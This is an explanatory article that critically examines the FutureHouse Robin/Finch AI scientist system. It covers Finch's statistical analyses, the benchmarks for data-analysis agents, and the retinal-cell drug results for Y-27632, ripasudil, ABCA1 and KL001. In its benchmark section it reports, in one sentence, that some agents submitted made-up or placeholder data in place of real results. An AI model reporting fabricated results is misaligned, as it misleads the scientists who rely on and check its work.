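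The next step was to correct for differences between plates. All the wells on one plate may be brighter than those on another because, for example, the plate sat longer before it was measured. The usual remedy is to divide each reading by the average of the solvent-only wells on the same plate. A reading of 300 on a plate where these controls average 150 then counts the same as a reading of 240 where they average 120, since both are twice the control. The researchers let Finch decide whether the plates differed and how to correct for any difference.

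To find out which drugs had increased the signal, they recommended the Dunnett test, which compares several treatments with one control. For each drug $i$ it calculates

$$t_i=\frac{\bar{x}_i-\bar{x}_0}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_0}}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average signal for the drug, $\bar{x}_0$ is the average for the control, $n_i$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of measurements, and $s$ is an estimate of how much repeated measurements vary. A large value means that the difference is bigger than chance variation would normally produce.

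An ordinary test has a 5% risk of a false alarm for each drug. If ten useless drugs were tested independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The Dunnett test requires a larger $t_i$, so that the risk is 5% for the whole set of drugs. It also accounts for every drug being compared with the same control.

The result depends on what counts as one measurement. Each well yields thousands of events, all from cells that received the same dose from the same pipette. Treating each cell as a separate measurement would make $n_i$ enormous and trivial differences look significant. Ghareeb and colleagues calculated an average for each well, which avoids the problem if the test then uses those averages. They did not mention this in the prompt, so Finch had to get it right by itself.

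The prompt ends with the design of the final bar chart, including the error bars and the asterisks for significant results, and an instruction not to stop before processing every file.

Some of the guidance is vague. Finch had to find gates that keep a "reasonable" percentage of events, but it received no figure. When Horstmann and colleagues added explicit measures and targets to their prompts, agents could monitor their own performance. An acceptable range for each gate might have helped Finch in the same way.

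Finch also did not subtract background light, the faint glow that cells give off even without beads. Its prompt had no such step, whereas the scientist who analysed the same data by hand used a well without beads to remove the background. Ghareeb and colleagues found that the background was minimal in their data, but in general it can change the answer considerably. If a drug raises the signal from 100 to 150 and 50 units of each are background, the increase is 1.5-fold before subtraction and 2-fold after it.

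Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch is "heavily reliant on prompt engineering by domain experts" for reliable results, and they hope that a later version will write or adapt its own prompts. In the announcement, however, Rodriques and colleagues listed data analysis among the things Robin had done autonomously. This is accurate for the coding, since Finch wrote and corrected its own programs, but people had already made many of the decisions that require expertise, including the choice of controls and the recommended statistical test.

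### Finding the genes that changed

The follow-up experiment on Y-27632 used RNA sequencing, in which a machine reads short fragments of RNA from the cells. A person matched these fragments to the human genome, producing a table of counts with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. Finch then ran a differential expression analysis to find genes whose activity differed between treated and untreated cells.

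The raw counts are not directly comparable. If the machine read twice as many fragments from one sample as from another, most genes would appear twice as active in it. Counts also vary between samples that received identical treatment. Finch used a standard R package called DESeq2, which deals with both problems in a statistical model. It assumes that the count for gene $i$ in sample $j$ varies around a mean $\mu_{ij}$, with

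$$\mu_{ij}=s_j\,q_{ij},\qquad \text{variance}=\mu_{ij}+\alpha_i\,\mu_{ij}^2$$

Here $s_j$ corrects for the amount of sequencing in the sample, $q_{ij}$ is the underlying activity of the gene, and $\alpha_i$ reflects how much that activity varies between similar samples. Finch's comparison used only six samples, too few to estimate $\alpha_i$ well for one gene at a time, so DESeq2 also uses data from other genes with similar counts. It then estimates the change in each gene's activity and divides that estimate by its uncertainty. A large ratio is unlikely to arise by chance.

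If none of 20,000 genes had changed, a 5% threshold would still flag about 1,000 of them by chance. DESeq2 therefore adjusts the p-values upwards, so that at an adjusted threshold of 0.05, no more than about 5% of the flagged genes should be false alarms. Finch used this threshold and also required a gene's activity to have at least doubled or halved.

Analysts can reasonably differ here too, for example over which rarely detected genes to exclude. Ghareeb and colleagues show a human analysis of the same experiment and consider it similar to Finch's. They say it used the same limit for the size of the change and a p-value of 0.05, but they don't mention adjusting the p-value. If it wasn't adjusted, the human analysis had a looser standard than Finch's.

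Finch also tested whether the genes on its list had related functions. It compared the list with a catalogue of known gene functions to find functions that appeared more often than expected. A different threshold in the earlier steps would produce a different list of genes and possibly different functions.

### Combining several runs

Trajectories can differ, so Robin can launch ten with the same files and prompt and then combine their findings. Ghareeb and colleagues present this variation as an advantage because it lets Finch explore several defensible analyses before Robin chooses between them by consensus.

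For the RNA data, the researchers pooled eight trajectories and reported that the same genes were significantly changed in over 50% of them, meaning at least five. They don't explain why they used eight trajectories or chose a 50% threshold. For the first round of flow cytometry, the plots in the main text come from one representative trajectory, with no measure of how well it agreed with the others.

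Pooling works well against random mistakes. Suppose that each trajectory has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a particular gene, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least five of the eight make the same mistake is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{8-k}\approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. The cost is that a majority vote can also discard real findings. If a change is subtle and each trajectory has only a 40% chance of detecting it, at least five will do so just 17% of the time. And if one trajectory finds a better way to gate the data than the other seven, the consensus will go with the seven.

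The calculation fails when the mistakes are not independent, and Finch's trajectories share the same data, prompt and starting software, and presumably the same language model. If someone had entered the wrong drug for a well in the accompanying file, all ten trajectories would repeat the error and still agree. They would also all miss a step that the prompt omits and the model would not add on its own. If there is a 10% chance of a shared error, the consensus has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, even with a thousand trajectories.

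Horstmann and colleagues ran each agent three times on each task to see how often repeated runs succeed or fail together. All three attempts had the same outcome in 73% of cases. Repetition did not help on one task, which was to track the positions of several flies through a video. Every attempt by every agent failed, though not necessarily because of the same mistake.

To catch a shared error, someone has to analyse the data differently, for example with another model, another method or a human analyst. Ghareeb and colleagues had a person reanalyse all three experiments. This revealed a discrepancy in the second round, where Finch's figure for ripasudil was a 7.5-fold increase and the person's was 1.75-fold. Human analyses can also be wrong. While preparing their tasks, Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in scientists' own code that peer review had missed.

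### How accurate are data-analysis agents?

FutureHouse and its collaborators introduced Finch in March 2025 together with BixBench, a set of questions that an agent can answer only by analysing real biological data. The original study reported accuracy of about 17% to 21% on questions with open answers, according to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, a preprint from April 2026. These figures are the best indication of how Finch performed when it was new, but they probably understate its reliability within Robin, where experts had written detailed prompts for a few familiar kinds of analysis.

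Scores have risen quickly since then. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of several agents that answered 169 of 205 BixBench questions correctly (82.4%). A group of earlier systems, including Edison Analysis, a product of FutureHouse's commercial spinout, scored between 30.0% and 42.4%. The new system was weaker on differential expression, the type of analysis Finch did on Robin's RNA data, where it answered 30 of 42 questions correctly. The team attributes this to the number of decisions that depend on each other, such as which samples to include and which genes to filter out. An early mistake can carry through to the final answer without making it look wrong.

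The same report also measured how much expert guidance helps an agent. Its system can consult 78 "skills", which are written procedures for particular analyses that cover the assumptions, recommended methods and expected output. With the model GPT-5.4, accuracy was 79.0% with all the skills and 42.4% with none. Finch's long prompt provided similar guidance for a single experiment. Finch is therefore not the only agent that relies on expert instructions, although a library of skills spares scientists from writing new instructions every time.

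Ambiguous questions caused some of the early failures. The DeepAutonomy Team checked BixBench and found questions with several valid interpretations, where the official answer depended on choices in the original scientist's notebook that the agent wasn't told about. Other researchers had already removed or rewritten ambiguous questions to make a cleaner set of 50. On that set, GPT-5.4 with a library of scientific skills got 44 right (88%) and Claude Opus 4.7 got 42 (84%). The set is too small for a difference of two answers to mean much, but both scores are far above the 2025 scores.

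Longer analyses are still difficult. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce 138 results, such as tables of gene activity. The work came from Edison Scientific and used a setup much like Robin's, in which a scientist chooses the question and methods and the agent does the analysis. An attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average.

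A computer program graded each result against the published one. For a table of gene counts, it gave separate scores for including the right genes, including the right samples and matching the numbers, then multiplied them. The pass mark was 0.8, so a table that scored 0.95, 1 and 0.84 would fail with 0.798. Koch and colleagues set the pass mark after experts had judged which of 25 results from agents kept the main biological meaning of the original.

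The best of the 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, so it got a passing grade on about half of the results in an average task. By mid-October 2026, the top score on Edison Scientific's leaderboard was 0.523, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Scores averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, but only 0.10 on tasks with more than 100.

Models' pass rates rose and then fell as the analysis got longer. They were 30% for results that come directly from raw data, such as gene counts, 44% for results one step further on, such as lists of changed genes, and 24% for results beyond that. Finch started its RNA analysis from a finished table of counts, so it skipped the first stage, which includes some of the work that agents found hard.

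Koch and colleagues also had a language model classify what went wrong. The lowest-scoring attempts were about twice as likely as average to have stopped too early or got stuck repeating a failed step. Some agents also submitted made-up or placeholder data instead of real results. The instruction to Finch not to stop early was evidently aimed at a common weakness that more recent models still have.

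Agents do better on shorter investigations with a definite answer. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* introduced a set of problems, based on real datasets, intended to test whether a model can find creative ways to analyse messy data. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on 5 November 2026, with a score of 81.11% and a time of about 18 minutes per problem.

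The fly study by Horstmann and colleagues shows the same contrast within a single laboratory's work. They divided the analysis into seven stages, from tracking flies on video to testing whether switching on certain nerve cells with light had changed how the flies walk. Agents reliably solved several stages in isolation, including calculating how the flies moved and recognising walking. Those running on Claude Opus 4.6 also passed the final statistical comparison when given the correct inputs. When agents had to do the whole analysis themselves, none passed that comparison, even with full instructions for every stage. This was partly because errors accumulated, but agents also did worse on some stages whose grades did not depend on earlier results. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble following long instructions and staying on task for so long.

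## What did the experiments on retinal cells find?

For dry macular degeneration, researchers tested a first round of drugs, ran an RNA sequencing experiment on the best one, and then tested a second round. A ROCK inhibitor performed best both times, Y-27632 in the first round and ripasudil in the second. The increases in both rounds seem fairly reliable, because a person who analysed the same data also found an increase. The size of ripasudil's effect is much less certain, because the published figures differ.

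### The phagocytosis test

Ghareeb and colleagues grew ARPE-19 cells in 96-well plates, starting with 10,000 cells per well. Once the cells had covered the bottom of a well, the researchers left them for seven more days without changing the medium, the liquid that feeds them. During that time the cells formed a single sheet and began to show the cobblestone pattern and dark pigment grains of RPE tissue.

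The researchers gave each well fresh medium containing either a drug or, for the controls, the solvent DMSO. An hour later they added about 10 micrograms of pHrodo beads to each well and gave the cells three hours to take them up. They describe no wash between these steps, so the drug was probably present for all four hours. They then used an enzyme to loosen the cells from the plastic, rinsed them and ran them through the flow cytometer, which recorded at least 4,000 events from each well. They measured phagocytosis as the average brightness of the live single cells in each well.

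The beads are made of material from the bacterium *E. coli*, with the acid-sensitive dye attached. Robin had suggested fluorescent outer segments, the material RPE cells clear in the eye, but the researchers chose beads because they were easier to get.

An advantage of the dye is that beads stuck to the outside of a cell stay dim, so they add little to the signal. But a drug could also raise the signal without increasing the number of beads inside the cell, by moving beads into the acidic compartment faster or making that compartment more acidic. The test can't distinguish these effects from extra uptake by itself. With a ROCK inhibitor, extra uptake is the more likely explanation, since these drugs act on the filaments that push the membrane around a particle.

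### Round one: Y-27632

In the first round of experiments described in the preprint, researchers tested Robin's five top-ranked treatments. One of them, the protein MFGE8, was also the positive control, a treatment already expected to work and included to check that the test can detect an increase. This made it an odd candidate, since a success would have confirmed what the researchers already expected.

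Robin took Y-27632 forward. According to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, Robin found that the drug nearly doubled phagocytosis compared with untreated cells, and a human analysis gave the same result. The figure comes from the 2026 version. In the text of the preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues gave no effect size for any of the five treatments, though they wrote that a human analysis confirmed Finch's results.

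The human analyst also plotted how many cells remained in each condition after all the gates. A toxic drug can leave a few survivors that look unusually bright, perhaps because the weaker cells have died or each survivor has more beads to itself, so a rise in brightness is more convincing when the number of cells holds steady.

The preprint's list of drugs and concentrations may explain why FutureHouse's announcement mentioned ten molecules in this round instead of five. The list contains 21 compounds, or 20 treatments if AICAR and TUDCA, which the laboratory used together, count as one. The preprint's text accounts for only 15 of these, five in the first round and ten in the second. If the laboratory tested ten in each round, the total would match the list, and the text would be missing five first-round drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues don't confirm this, and the list doesn't show which drugs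 were tested in which round.

One clear success among the five highest-ranked drugs would be more impressive than one among ten. It would also help to know how the missing five performed, because drugs that failed are the only evidence of how often Robin's reasoning goes wrong.

### Which genes did Y-27632 change?

After the first round, Robin proposed sequencing the RNA of cells treated with Y-27632. The drug blocks ROCK, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins already in the cell, so it can rearrange the cell's skeleton without switching any gene on or off. Earlier research had attributed the drug's effect on phagocytosis to this rearrangement. RNA sequencing was a reasonable next step because it could show whether the drug also changed gene activity.

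The researchers repeated the phagocytosis experiment in larger wells, extracted the RNA and sequenced twelve samples. Finch used six of them to compare cells that had taken up beads with Y-27632 present and cells that had taken up beads without it. Ghareeb and colleagues call the second group "untreated" or "wildtype" when describing Finch's analysis, but a DMSO control when describing the human analysis. They probably mean the same samples. If the control cells received no DMSO, the solvent could account for some of the differences between the groups.

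Y-27632 changed the activity of three broad groups of genes. The first group helps to organise actin filaments. The second takes part in signalling by small GTPases, a family of molecular switches that includes Rho, the protein that turns ROCK on. Changes in these two groups are unsurprising for a drug that blocks ROCK. The third group is involved in autophagy, in which a cell breaks down its own worn-out parts. Autophagy and phagocytosis begin differently but deliver their contents to the same acidic compartment for digestion.

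From these results, Ghareeb and colleagues suggest that Y-27632 helps cells in two ways, first by rearranging their internal skeleton so that they take in more, and then by changing the activity of autophagy genes so that they clear what they have taken in. The bead test is consistent with the first effect, but the second is more speculative. A bead lights up when it reaches the cell's acidic compartment, whether or not the cell then digests it, so the test doesn't measure clearance. A list of altered autophagy genes doesn't show whether clearance improved either, because some autophagy genes speed the process up and others slow it down.

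### ABCA1

The gene that drew the most attention was *ABCA1*, whose activity rose threefold with an adjusted p-value of $2.13\times10^{-83}$. That number looks extraordinary for a comparison of six samples, but it is less strange once one works backwards from it. For a p-value this small, the change that DESeq2 estimates, written as a base-2 logarithm, has to be roughly 20 times its standard error (the measure of its uncertainty):

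$$\frac{\log_2 3}{\text{standard error}}\approx\frac{1.58}{0.08}\approx 20$$

A standard error of 0.08 on this scale puts the true change between about 2.7-fold and 3.3-fold. That precision is good but plausible for an active gene in cells from a single line under controlled conditions. The p-value shows that *ABCA1* expression almost certainly differed between these two sets of samples. It doesn't measure how much the gene matters or show whether another person's cells would respond the same way.

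The protein ABCA1 sits in the cell's outer membrane and pumps out fats. It passes cholesterol and phospholipids, the main building blocks of membranes, to carrier proteins outside the cell, which take them away. RPE cells particularly need such a pump because the outer segments they swallow are stacks of membrane. Lewis, Castillo and colleagues describe clearing these segments as a daily task that stops light-damaged debris from building up. An RPE cell therefore takes in a large amount of fat every day and has to use it or get rid of it.

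Poor disposal of fat could plausibly contribute to macular degeneration. In *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, Si, Zheng and Zhao (2023) report that the main changes in the dry form occur in the RPE and in Bruch's membrane, the thin layer beneath it. They link long-term damage to the RPE with the formation of drusen, the fatty deposits that doctors look for when they diagnose the disease.

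Ghareeb and colleagues also note that ABCA1 belongs to the same protein family as ABCA4, which other researchers have proposed as a target in macular disease, and that it loads fat onto apolipoprotein E, another proposed target. The link to apolipoprotein E is more informative because the two proteins work together. The resemblance to ABCA4 is weak evidence about ABCA1, since members of a protein family can do quite different jobs. According to Clinical Laboratory International, researchers had already linked the *ABCA1* gene to susceptibility to the disease.

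So there are decent reasons to be interested in ABCA1. But the experiment leaves its part in the drug's effect open, because at least three explanations would produce the same rise:

- More ABCA1 could help the cell to swallow more, for example by changing the make-up of its outer membrane.
- The order could be the reverse. A cell that swallows more has more material to process and may make more pumps in response.
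- Blocking ROCK could raise *ABCA1* and phagocytosis separately, with neither affecting the other.

The timing counts somewhat against the first explanation. The whole bead test took four hours, and a cell has to turn a gene's RNA into protein and move the protein to the membrane before the protein can act. The effect of ROCK inhibitors on the cell's skeleton needs no new protein and can begin almost at once. The test material also complicates the second explanation, because *E. coli* doesn't make cholesterol and the beads would not load a cell with it as outer segments would.

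Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that further work is needed to find out whether the changes are specific to Y-27632 or would follow from anything that strongly increases phagocytosis. Their data may already partly answer this. If the other six samples include cells that received the drug but no beads, comparing those with cells that received neither would show whether *ABCA1* rises without any phagocytosis. The preprint does not report this comparison, only a different one.

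A direct test would be to silence *ABCA1* and then add Y-27632. If the drug still raised phagocytosis as much as before, the pump could not be responsible. Raising *ABCA1* expression without the drug would show whether the pump is enough to produce the effect. The preprint reports neither experiment, nor any measurement of the ABCA1 protein.

ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that AI systems are good at finding patterns in large datasets but weaker at working out causes. As evidence it cites Finch's scores of 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks, a gap that Robin's developers attribute to the many steps of mechanistic reasoning in bioinformatics. This may well be true in general, but the main difficulty with ABCA1 is that even an expert couldn't have identified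 the cause from the same six samples. That would have taken another experiment, which Robin could in principle have proposed.

The preprint's abstract also overstates the RNA result's connection to ripasudil by presenting the sequencing as a follow-up to explain how that drug increases phagocytosis. In the body of the paper, the sequenced cells received Y-27632, and ripasudil appears only afterwards. The two drugs block the same enzyme, so ripasudil may well raise *ABCA1* too, but the preprint contains no sequencing of cells treated with it.

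### Round two: ripasudil

According to Rodriques and colleagues, Robin used the data from the first round of drug tests to propose a new list of candidates, and the laboratory tested ten of them. The preprint presents the sequencing and the new list as two separate things that Robin did next, but Tran writes in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, a news report on the preprint, that the list built on the discovery about *ABCA1*. Once Y-27632 had worked, looking for another ROCK inhibitor was an obvious move, and ripasudil was attractive because doctors already use it in the eye.

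Ripasudil gave the largest increase of the drugs tested. Finch calculated a result 7.5 times that of the DMSO control, an increase of 650%. The human analysis of the same data, which Ghareeb and colleagues mention in a parenthesis and show in the supplement, gave 1.75 times the control, an increase of 75%. The smaller increase is respectable for a test like this, but the larger one would be spectacular.

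The only difference that Ghareeb and colleagues describe between the analyses is that the human analyst subtracted background light. This is unlikely to explain why the human analyst found a 1.75-fold increase and Finch found a 7.5-fold increase. The background was minimal, and subtracting it makes a fold increase larger, so the human analyst should have got the higher figure. For subtraction to turn a ratio of 1.75 into 7.5, background would have to make up 88% of the control signal, and Finch would have to be the one that subtracted it.

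The supplement's captions describe the background as "gated out", which could also mean that the analyst excluded every cell no brighter than a cell without beads. The human analysis would then average only the cells that had taken up beads. If ripasudil mainly caused more cells to take up beads, this average would miss much of its effect. For example, 20% of the control cells might take up beads and reach a brightness of 100, while 86% of the treated cells do so and reach 175, with all other cells at zero. The average over all cells would rise 7.5-fold, and the average over cells with beads would rise only 1.75-fold. Both analyses would be correct, but they would measure different things. However, this reading requires the gate to exclude four-fifths of the control cells, which is hard to reconcile with a background that "proved minimal".

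The human charts also show two versions of the signal. The gross signal is the brightness relative to the control, and the net signal seems to be what remains after subtracting the control. Ghareeb and colleagues don't say which version the 1.75 comes from, but both versions are far below 7.5 either way. If 1.75 is the gross figure, the net increase is 0.75 times the control, and if it is the net figure, the gross one is 2.75.

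The remaining possible explanation is the choices Finch made itself, such as where to put the gates and how to correct for differences between plates. An average is also sensitive to a few extreme values. If 90% of the events in the ripasudil wells were 1.75 times as bright as the control and the other 10% were clumps about 59 times as bright, the average would be 7.5. The median, which is the brightness of the middle cell, would have been much less affected by the clumps. It isn't clear from the preprint whether 7.5 came from one trajectory or from several that agreed. A single run with a badly placed gate would be the simplest explanation, but there isn't enough published material to confirm it.

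The 2026 paper gives a different figure for Finch's analysis, while the human figure stays the same.

| Drug and version | Robin's analysis | Human analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Y-27632, 2025 preprint | no figure in the text | no figure in the text |
| Y-27632, 2026 paper | nearly 2-fold | nearly 2-fold |
| Ripasudil, 2025 preprint | 7.5-fold | 1.75-fold |
| Ripasudil, 2026 paper | 1.89-fold | 1.75-fold |

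The difference between 1.89 and 1.75 is small enough that it could come from ordinary choices about gating. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that Ghareeb and colleagues attribute such differences to the ambiguity of biological data, which can lead both people and AI systems to different conclusions. That explanation works for 1.89, but 7.5 looks much more like a mistake, especially since the revised figure is so close to the human one. Neither FutureHouse's update of May 2026 nor Ghareeb's note for Edison Scientific mentions the change, so people who read only those announcements would not know that the headline number had fallen by three-quarters.

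### Did the second round improve on the first?

Ghareeb and colleagues present ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 as evidence that Robin can refine its ideas from one round to the next. This seemed convincing when ripasudil's reported increase in phagocytosis was 7.5-fold. The revised figure is 1.89-fold, and Y-27632 had raised it nearly 2-fold in the first round, so the results show no progress between rounds.

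Comparing numbers from different days is risky because the cells, beads and instrument all vary. Comparing the drugs within the second round is fairer, and there the preprint reports that ripasudil did better than Y-27632. But if Y-27632 scored nearly 2 in one experiment and less than 1.89 in the next, the variation between experiments may be about as large as the difference between the drugs. The ripasudil was also five times as concentrated, and Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

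Choosing the best of several drugs also biases the estimate of its effect upward. If ten drugs all had exactly the same true effect, random error would still put one of them first, and on average its reading would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The Dunnett test guards against declaring a useless drug effective, but it doesn't correct this overestimate. The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment with the winner alone and report the second result. Y-27632 did go through the bead test again for the RNA sequencing, but the preprint gives no uptake figure from that repeat, and it describes no repeat for ripasudil.

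The second round supports a narrower conclusion, that Y-27632 is less likely to have worked through an unrelated side effect, because two ROCK-blocking drugs with different chemical structures both increased the uptake of beads. This result also fits with what was known about ROCK and the cell's skeleton.

### KL001 and the cell's clock

The *Nature* version gave KL001 a larger role. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, a short guide to the system, lists it as a second hit after ripasudil. KL001 targets the circadian rhythm, the internal cycle of about 24 hours that most cells in the body follow.

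The cycle comes from a loop of proteins that switch off their own production. The proteins CLOCK and BMAL1 turn on many genes, including those for the period and cryptochrome proteins. As period and cryptochrome build up, they move into the nucleus and block CLOCK and BMAL1. Production of period and cryptochrome then falls, the cell gradually breaks down what remains of them, and CLOCK and BMAL1 become active again. Each cycle takes about a day.

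KL001 attaches to cryptochrome and protects it from being broken down. Cryptochrome then blocks CLOCK and BMAL1 for longer, which slows the clock and reduces the daily swing in the activity of the genes they control. This is why Hirota and colleagues classed such molecules as activators of cryptochrome. Ghareeb and colleagues cite Hirota and colleagues' 2012 paper for KL001.

Phagocytosis in the retina follows a daily rhythm, which is a good reason to connect it with the clock. Rods, the light-sensing cells for dim light, shed many of their tips in a burst around dawn, and the RPE's uptake peaks soon afterwards. In animals the burst continues for some days in constant darkness, so it follows an internal rhythm and isn't just a reaction to light. RPE cells have their own clocks, and a drug that acts on those clocks might keep the cells in a state in which they take up more. If KL001 works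 this way, then because it strengthens the block on CLOCK and BMAL1, some of the genes those proteins turn on presumably hold phagocytosis back under normal conditions.

A rise in uptake in a three-hour test is hard to interpret for a drug of this kind, though. If a cell's uptake swings 50% above and below its average over 24 hours, a three-hour test at the peak would measure almost three times as much uptake as one at the lowest point. A drug that only shifted the time of the peak would leave the day's total unchanged, but it could look like a strong enhancer or an inhibitor depending on the hour of the test. To show a lasting benefit, researchers would have to measure uptake at several times across at least one full day.

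Conditions in the dish add to the uncertainty. Cultured cells tend to drift out of step with each other, so a well may contain cells at every stage of the circadian cycle, but fresh medium can set many of their clocks to the same point. The cells in Robin's test had gone a week without fresh medium and then received some together with the drug. The controls received it too, so the medium can't explain a difference between them and the treated cells, but the test may have measured KL001's effect at only one phase of the cycle. Four hours is also only a sixth of a cycle. KL001 could still have acted in that time by changing the activity of a few fast-responding genes, or it could have worked through something other than the clock.

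FutureHouse's update and Ghareeb's note give no effect size for KL001, and *Put the Lab in the Loop* counts only Y-27632 and ripasudil as effective. KL001 is scientifically the most surprising idea of the three, and for now it has the least public evidence.

### Tests in primary cells

The other addition in 2026 was a set of tests in primary human RPE stem cells. ARPE-19 cells all descend from one donor and have adapted to growing in plastic dishes, so a drug might have an effect on them that it would not have on RPE cells in general. Finding the same effect in cells taken more recently from human tissue would make it much less likely that the effect is limited to ARPE-19 cells.

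Rodriques and colleagues describe the new tests as "validation", as does Ghareeb's note. Neither text gives numerical results, the names of the compounds tested in the primary cells or the number of donors. The number of donors matters because Y-27632 earlier succeeded in donor cells that were poor at phagocytosis, so the size of the effect may depend on whose cells are tested. Testing a hundred wells of cells from one donor would measure the effect precisely only for that person, so a few wells from each of ten donors would be better evidence of whether the drug works in most people's cells.

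## Do the cell results show that ripasudil could treat patients?

The cell results make ripasudil a reasonable drug to study further, but they fall well short of showing that it would slow vision loss. The drug helped a laboratory cell line take in bacterial particles. To help a patient, it would have to make cells in an ageing eye take in more outer segments, at a dose that can reach the retina, and keep doing so for years without harm. The extra uptake would then have to protect vision. According to Nature Asia, the researchers say that such treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

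### From bacterial beads to outer segments

RPE cells recognise a shed outer segment by phosphatidylserine, a fat that appears on its surface and marks it for removal. Two proteins link this fat to receptors on the RPE cell. MFGE8 attaches to αvβ5 integrin, and GAS6 attaches to MERTK. The cell then breaks up the segment and swallows it. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* that mutations in the *MERTK* gene cause an inherited disease in which people lose their sight early.

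The *E. coli* material on Robin's beads doesn't carry the same signal, so cells probably take it up largely through other receptors. The bead test could therefore miss a drug that works in the eye by strengthening the MERTK route, or pick out a drug that fails in the eye because it only makes cells better at swallowing bacteria.

This is less of a worry for ROCK inhibitors than for most drugs, because they act on filaments that a cell needs to swallow either kind of particle. In a 2021 paper that the preprint cites, Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann also reported that blocking Rho kinase was enough to restore phagocytic capacity to RPE cells without MERTK. So ripasudil would probably increase the uptake of outer segments, though the bead result can't predict by how much. The beads are a weaker guide for Robin's other candidates, and some of the drugs that failed may be worth retesting.

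Schreiter and colleagues showed that a large screen with outer segments is feasible. They grew RPE cells from human embryonic stem cells in 384-well plates, treated them with a drug for an hour, added fluorescent outer segments and counted the segments under a microscope three hours later. These timings match Robin's test. They screened 1,600 compounds four times each and selected those that scored at least three standard deviations above normal in at least two runs. The only enhancers left after the first round of repeats were the antibiotic ramoplanin and pyrithione zinc, an ingredient of anti-dandruff shampoo.

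Several of the original hits were false leads. Three compounds fluoresced on their own, others lost their effect when the test was repeated, and one seemed to be killing cells. The preprint doesn't describe checking whether ripasudil fluoresces, but this is unlikely to matter because the beads' dye is deep red, and few drugs fluoresce in that part of the spectrum.

Two hits in 1,600 is a far lower rate than Robin's one clear success among five or ten drugs in the first round. There was some reason to expect the drugs Robin chose to work, which may explain part of the difference. But the two studies also used different cells, particles and cut-offs, so the bead test may be easier to pass. Measuring how well bead results predict outer-segment results would require testing the same set of drugs both ways, and the preprint does not do this.

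### Laboratory cells and native RPE

ARPE-19 cells come from a 19-year-old donor, which makes them less suited to studying a disease of old age. They also multiply in plastic dishes, whereas RPE cells in an adult eye rarely divide and must last a lifetime.

In the eye, RPE forms a tight barrier between the retina and its blood supply. Outer segments arrive at its top surface, while signals to the blood vessels leave mostly from the bottom. ARPE-19 cells tend to form leakier sheets and can take months in culture to develop some features of mature tissue, but in Robin's test they had only a week after covering the well. This matters especially for a ROCK inhibitor, because a loosely organised cell may rearrange its skeleton differently from one packed tightly among its neighbours.

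RPE grown from stem cells is closer to the real tissue, but it isn't a perfect copy either. Liu, Tang and colleagues write in *3D epigenomic landscape of the human retinal pigment epithelium* that transplants of such cells have so far produced only modest gains in vision, and that researchers don't fully understand which molecular features make RPE work.

Another limitation is that the ARPE-19 cells were healthy. Robin's test measures whether a drug can raise uptake above normal, while a patient needs a drug that corrects a defect. Other groups have built models that include the defect. In 2021, researchers at the US National Eye Institute found two drug candidates using stem-cell-derived RPE that reproduces features of dry macular degeneration (National Eye Institute, *NIH researchers identify potential AMD drugs with stem-cell based research tool*, 2021). The institute's researchers also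 tested the diabetes drug metformin on RPE lacking ABCA4, a model of the inherited condition Stargardt disease, and found that it restored the cells' ability to process outer segments (Foundation Fighting Blindness, 2024). For ROCK inhibitors, the nearest equivalent is the earlier finding that Y-27632 helped donor cells that were poor at phagocytosis.

The primary RPE stem cells that FutureHouse added in 2026 partly address the problem. These cells can multiply in a dish and then mature into RPE again, and the company Luxa Biotechnology makes an experimental transplant from them. The value of the new tests depends on whether the cells had matured before they received the drug, because clearing outer segments is a function of mature RPE, and a cell that is still multiplying may control its internal skeleton quite differently.

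### What a single dose can show

Ghareeb and colleagues tested each drug at one concentration. They looked up doses that other researchers had used in cell culture and, where they found several, took the highest. They used 100 micromolar (μM) for ripasudil, from a study of eye inflammation, and 20 μM for Y-27632, from a study of wound healing in the cornea. A high dose is sensible in a first screen because it makes a useful drug harder to miss. But a single high dose of each drug can't show which is more potent, meaning which needs a lower concentration to have a given effect.

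Pharmacologists often describe the effect $E$ of a drug at concentration $C$ with the equation

$$E=E_{\max}\,\frac{C}{C+EC_{50}}$$

where $E_{\max}$ is the largest effect that the drug can produce and $EC_{50}$ is the concentration that produces half of it. Suppose that both drugs have the same $E_{\max}$, and that the $EC_{50}$ is 5 μM for Y-27632 and 20 μM for ripasudil. Y-27632 would then reach 80% of its maximum at 20 μM, and ripasudil would reach 83% of its maximum at 100 μM. Ripasudil would come out slightly ahead in the test despite being four times less potent.

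The true values may well favour ripasudil. In tests on the purified enzyme, it blocks half of ROCK's activity at about 0.02 to 0.05 μM. Drugs usually need higher concentrations in living cells, but 100 μM is at least 2,000 times as much. At that level, ripasudil should also block other enzymes, including protein kinase A, which loses half its activity at about 2 μM. Some of the extra uptake could come from blocking these other enzymes, and that part would disappear at a dose that blocks only ROCK.

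Schreiter and colleagues retested their hits at 5, 10 and 20 μM and found that the effect can depend heavily on the dose. Pyrithione zinc increased uptake at 20 μM but not at 10 μM, the concentration used in the original screen. Ramoplanin worked from 5 μM when the bridging proteins were absent, but needed 10 μM when they were present.

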